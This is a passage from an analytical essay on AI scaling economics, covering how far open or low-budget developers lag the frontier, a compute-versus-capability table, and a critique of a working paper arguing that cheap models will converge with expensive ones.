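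The harness can reverse the order of a small system and a frontier one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part of the foundation's 2026 contest, where entries have to run offline, with 72.56%. That is above Astra's score in the standard harness and far below its score with the adapter. The team's entry for an earlier stage of the contest was a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem and solves it by writing and running Python code. The contest used a different set of hidden games, and the team built its software for this one test. A small model with specialised software can therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3, but comparing the models themselves would require running both in the same harness with the same budget.

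### Two opposite conclusions from one lag

The lag alone does not show whether scale works or whether it gives a lasting advantage. Some people infer from a short lag that scale gives little lasting advantage, since smaller developers soon do the same work. Others infer from the persistence of a gap that scale works, since the developers with the most compute stay in front.

A simple calculation shows the problem with the first. Suppose frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI measured, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. The frontier's effective compute, which counts both, then grows 14-fold a year. A follower that uses the same methods with 1/h of the frontier's compute is behind by

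lag = ln h / ln 14 years

| Follower's compute | 1/3 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 5 months | 10 months | 21 months |

The scaling exponent does not appear in the formula for the lag. Two models with the same recipe reach the same loss when they have the same effective compute, whether a tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss or only 3%. The lag therefore depends on how quickly the frontier moves and how far behind the follower's resources are, not on how much capability each increase brings. When compute grows very fast, a short lag is expected even if scale matters a great deal.

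Besides published methods, followers also inherit the outputs of frontier models and other companies' base models, which add to their embodied compute. This shortens the lag and secret methods lengthen it, but neither changes how important scale is.

The second conclusion fails because companies at the frontier differ from their followers in much more than compute. They have unpublished methods, more staff, and many paying customers. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. Epoch AI's data show how loosely compute and capability match across companies:

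| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as high as Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier and used about 86 times as much compute by estimate. Open models gained 15 points in the 13 months between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, while their compute less than doubled. Reasoning training, better data and distillation must account for most of that gain. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but even a large error would leave Kimi K2.5 far below Grok 4 in compute. These results don't rule out that Moonshot would have gained from 86 times as much compute, because nobody has trained that model.

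The best argument for the first conclusion is the trend in the lag. If closed companies keep increasing their compute faster than open ones, the open companies should fall further behind. 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026* quotes Lambert's surprise that the margin did not grow, given the differences in compute, especially since the second half of 2025. This is evidence that something offsets the difference in compute, but distillation and the spread of methods could explain it just as well as weak returns to scale could. The difference in compute may also have grown less than people assumed, since most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

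### A fixed budget against a growing one

The MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson go further and argue in a working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that cheap models will eventually perform almost as well as the most expensive ones (summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI*, 2026). They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a frontier developer who also starts at $1,000 but multiplies that spending by 3.6 every year. At about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP, or 19 days on a gaming card.

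Their model assumes that both developers train on the same kind of data and that loss follows a formula like Chinchilla's. It also assumes that compute per dollar doubles about every two years as chips improve, and that better methods double effective compute every eight months, benefiting both developers equally.

Together, better chips and methods multiply the meek developer's effective compute by 4 each year. The frontier developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3.6 = 14.4 each year. The table uses these growth rates with an exponent of 0.155 and an initial reducible loss of 0.90, both close to the 2022 Chinchilla fit.

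| Years | Frontier budget | Meek reducible loss | Frontier reducible loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 3 | $47,000 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 5 | $605,000 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 10 | $366 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $221 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The difference grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer spends more every year. It shrinks because the frontier model has almost no reducible loss left, while the meek model still has plenty. The researchers say a user would need to see more and more text to tell the two models apart. They also expect diminishing returns from extra thinking time, though they consider the data on this sparse.

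The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about capability also assumes that equal differences in loss matter equally wherever they occur. Other measures of the gap keep growing in the same model. The ratio between the two reducible losses reaches 7 after ten years. The lag, which is the measure that Raschka and Epoch AI use, also grows every year. The meek developer needs 9.6 years to reach the loss that the frontier developer reaches in 5, and 19 years to reach the loss that the frontier developer reaches in 10.

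Which measure matters depends on how capability changes as loss nears its floor. Gopher and Chinchilla had nearly the same predicted loss but clearly different exam scores. Small differences can also add up over long tasks. If one system completes each step correctly 99.9% of the time and another 99.99%, a user would hardly notice the difference in a single step. Over 1,000 steps that must all succeed, the first finishes 37% of the time and the second 90%. Errors would add up less in systems that detect and correct their own mistakes, but a small gap in loss could still make a large difference in usefulness on long tasks.

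Many tasks, however, have a ceiling. Once a model can translate a letter or answer a school question correctly, a better model brings little benefit, so the meek model does catch up on such tasks. The researchers warn that convergence on a benchmark may reflect the limits of the test rather than general intelligence. They also say their argument might fail in some cases, including new paradigms, models that learn beyond human data from synthetic text, and contests between opponents, where a small advantage can decide the outcome.

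The assumption that better methods help everyone equally is also doubtful, because small runs gained far less than large ones in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If that continues, the meek developer's effective compute will grow more slowly than fourfold a year, and convergence in loss will take longer. The model also leaves out distillation, which would speed up convergence, and cheap fine-tuning of existing models, which affects today's benchmark gap far more than a decade-long convergence does.
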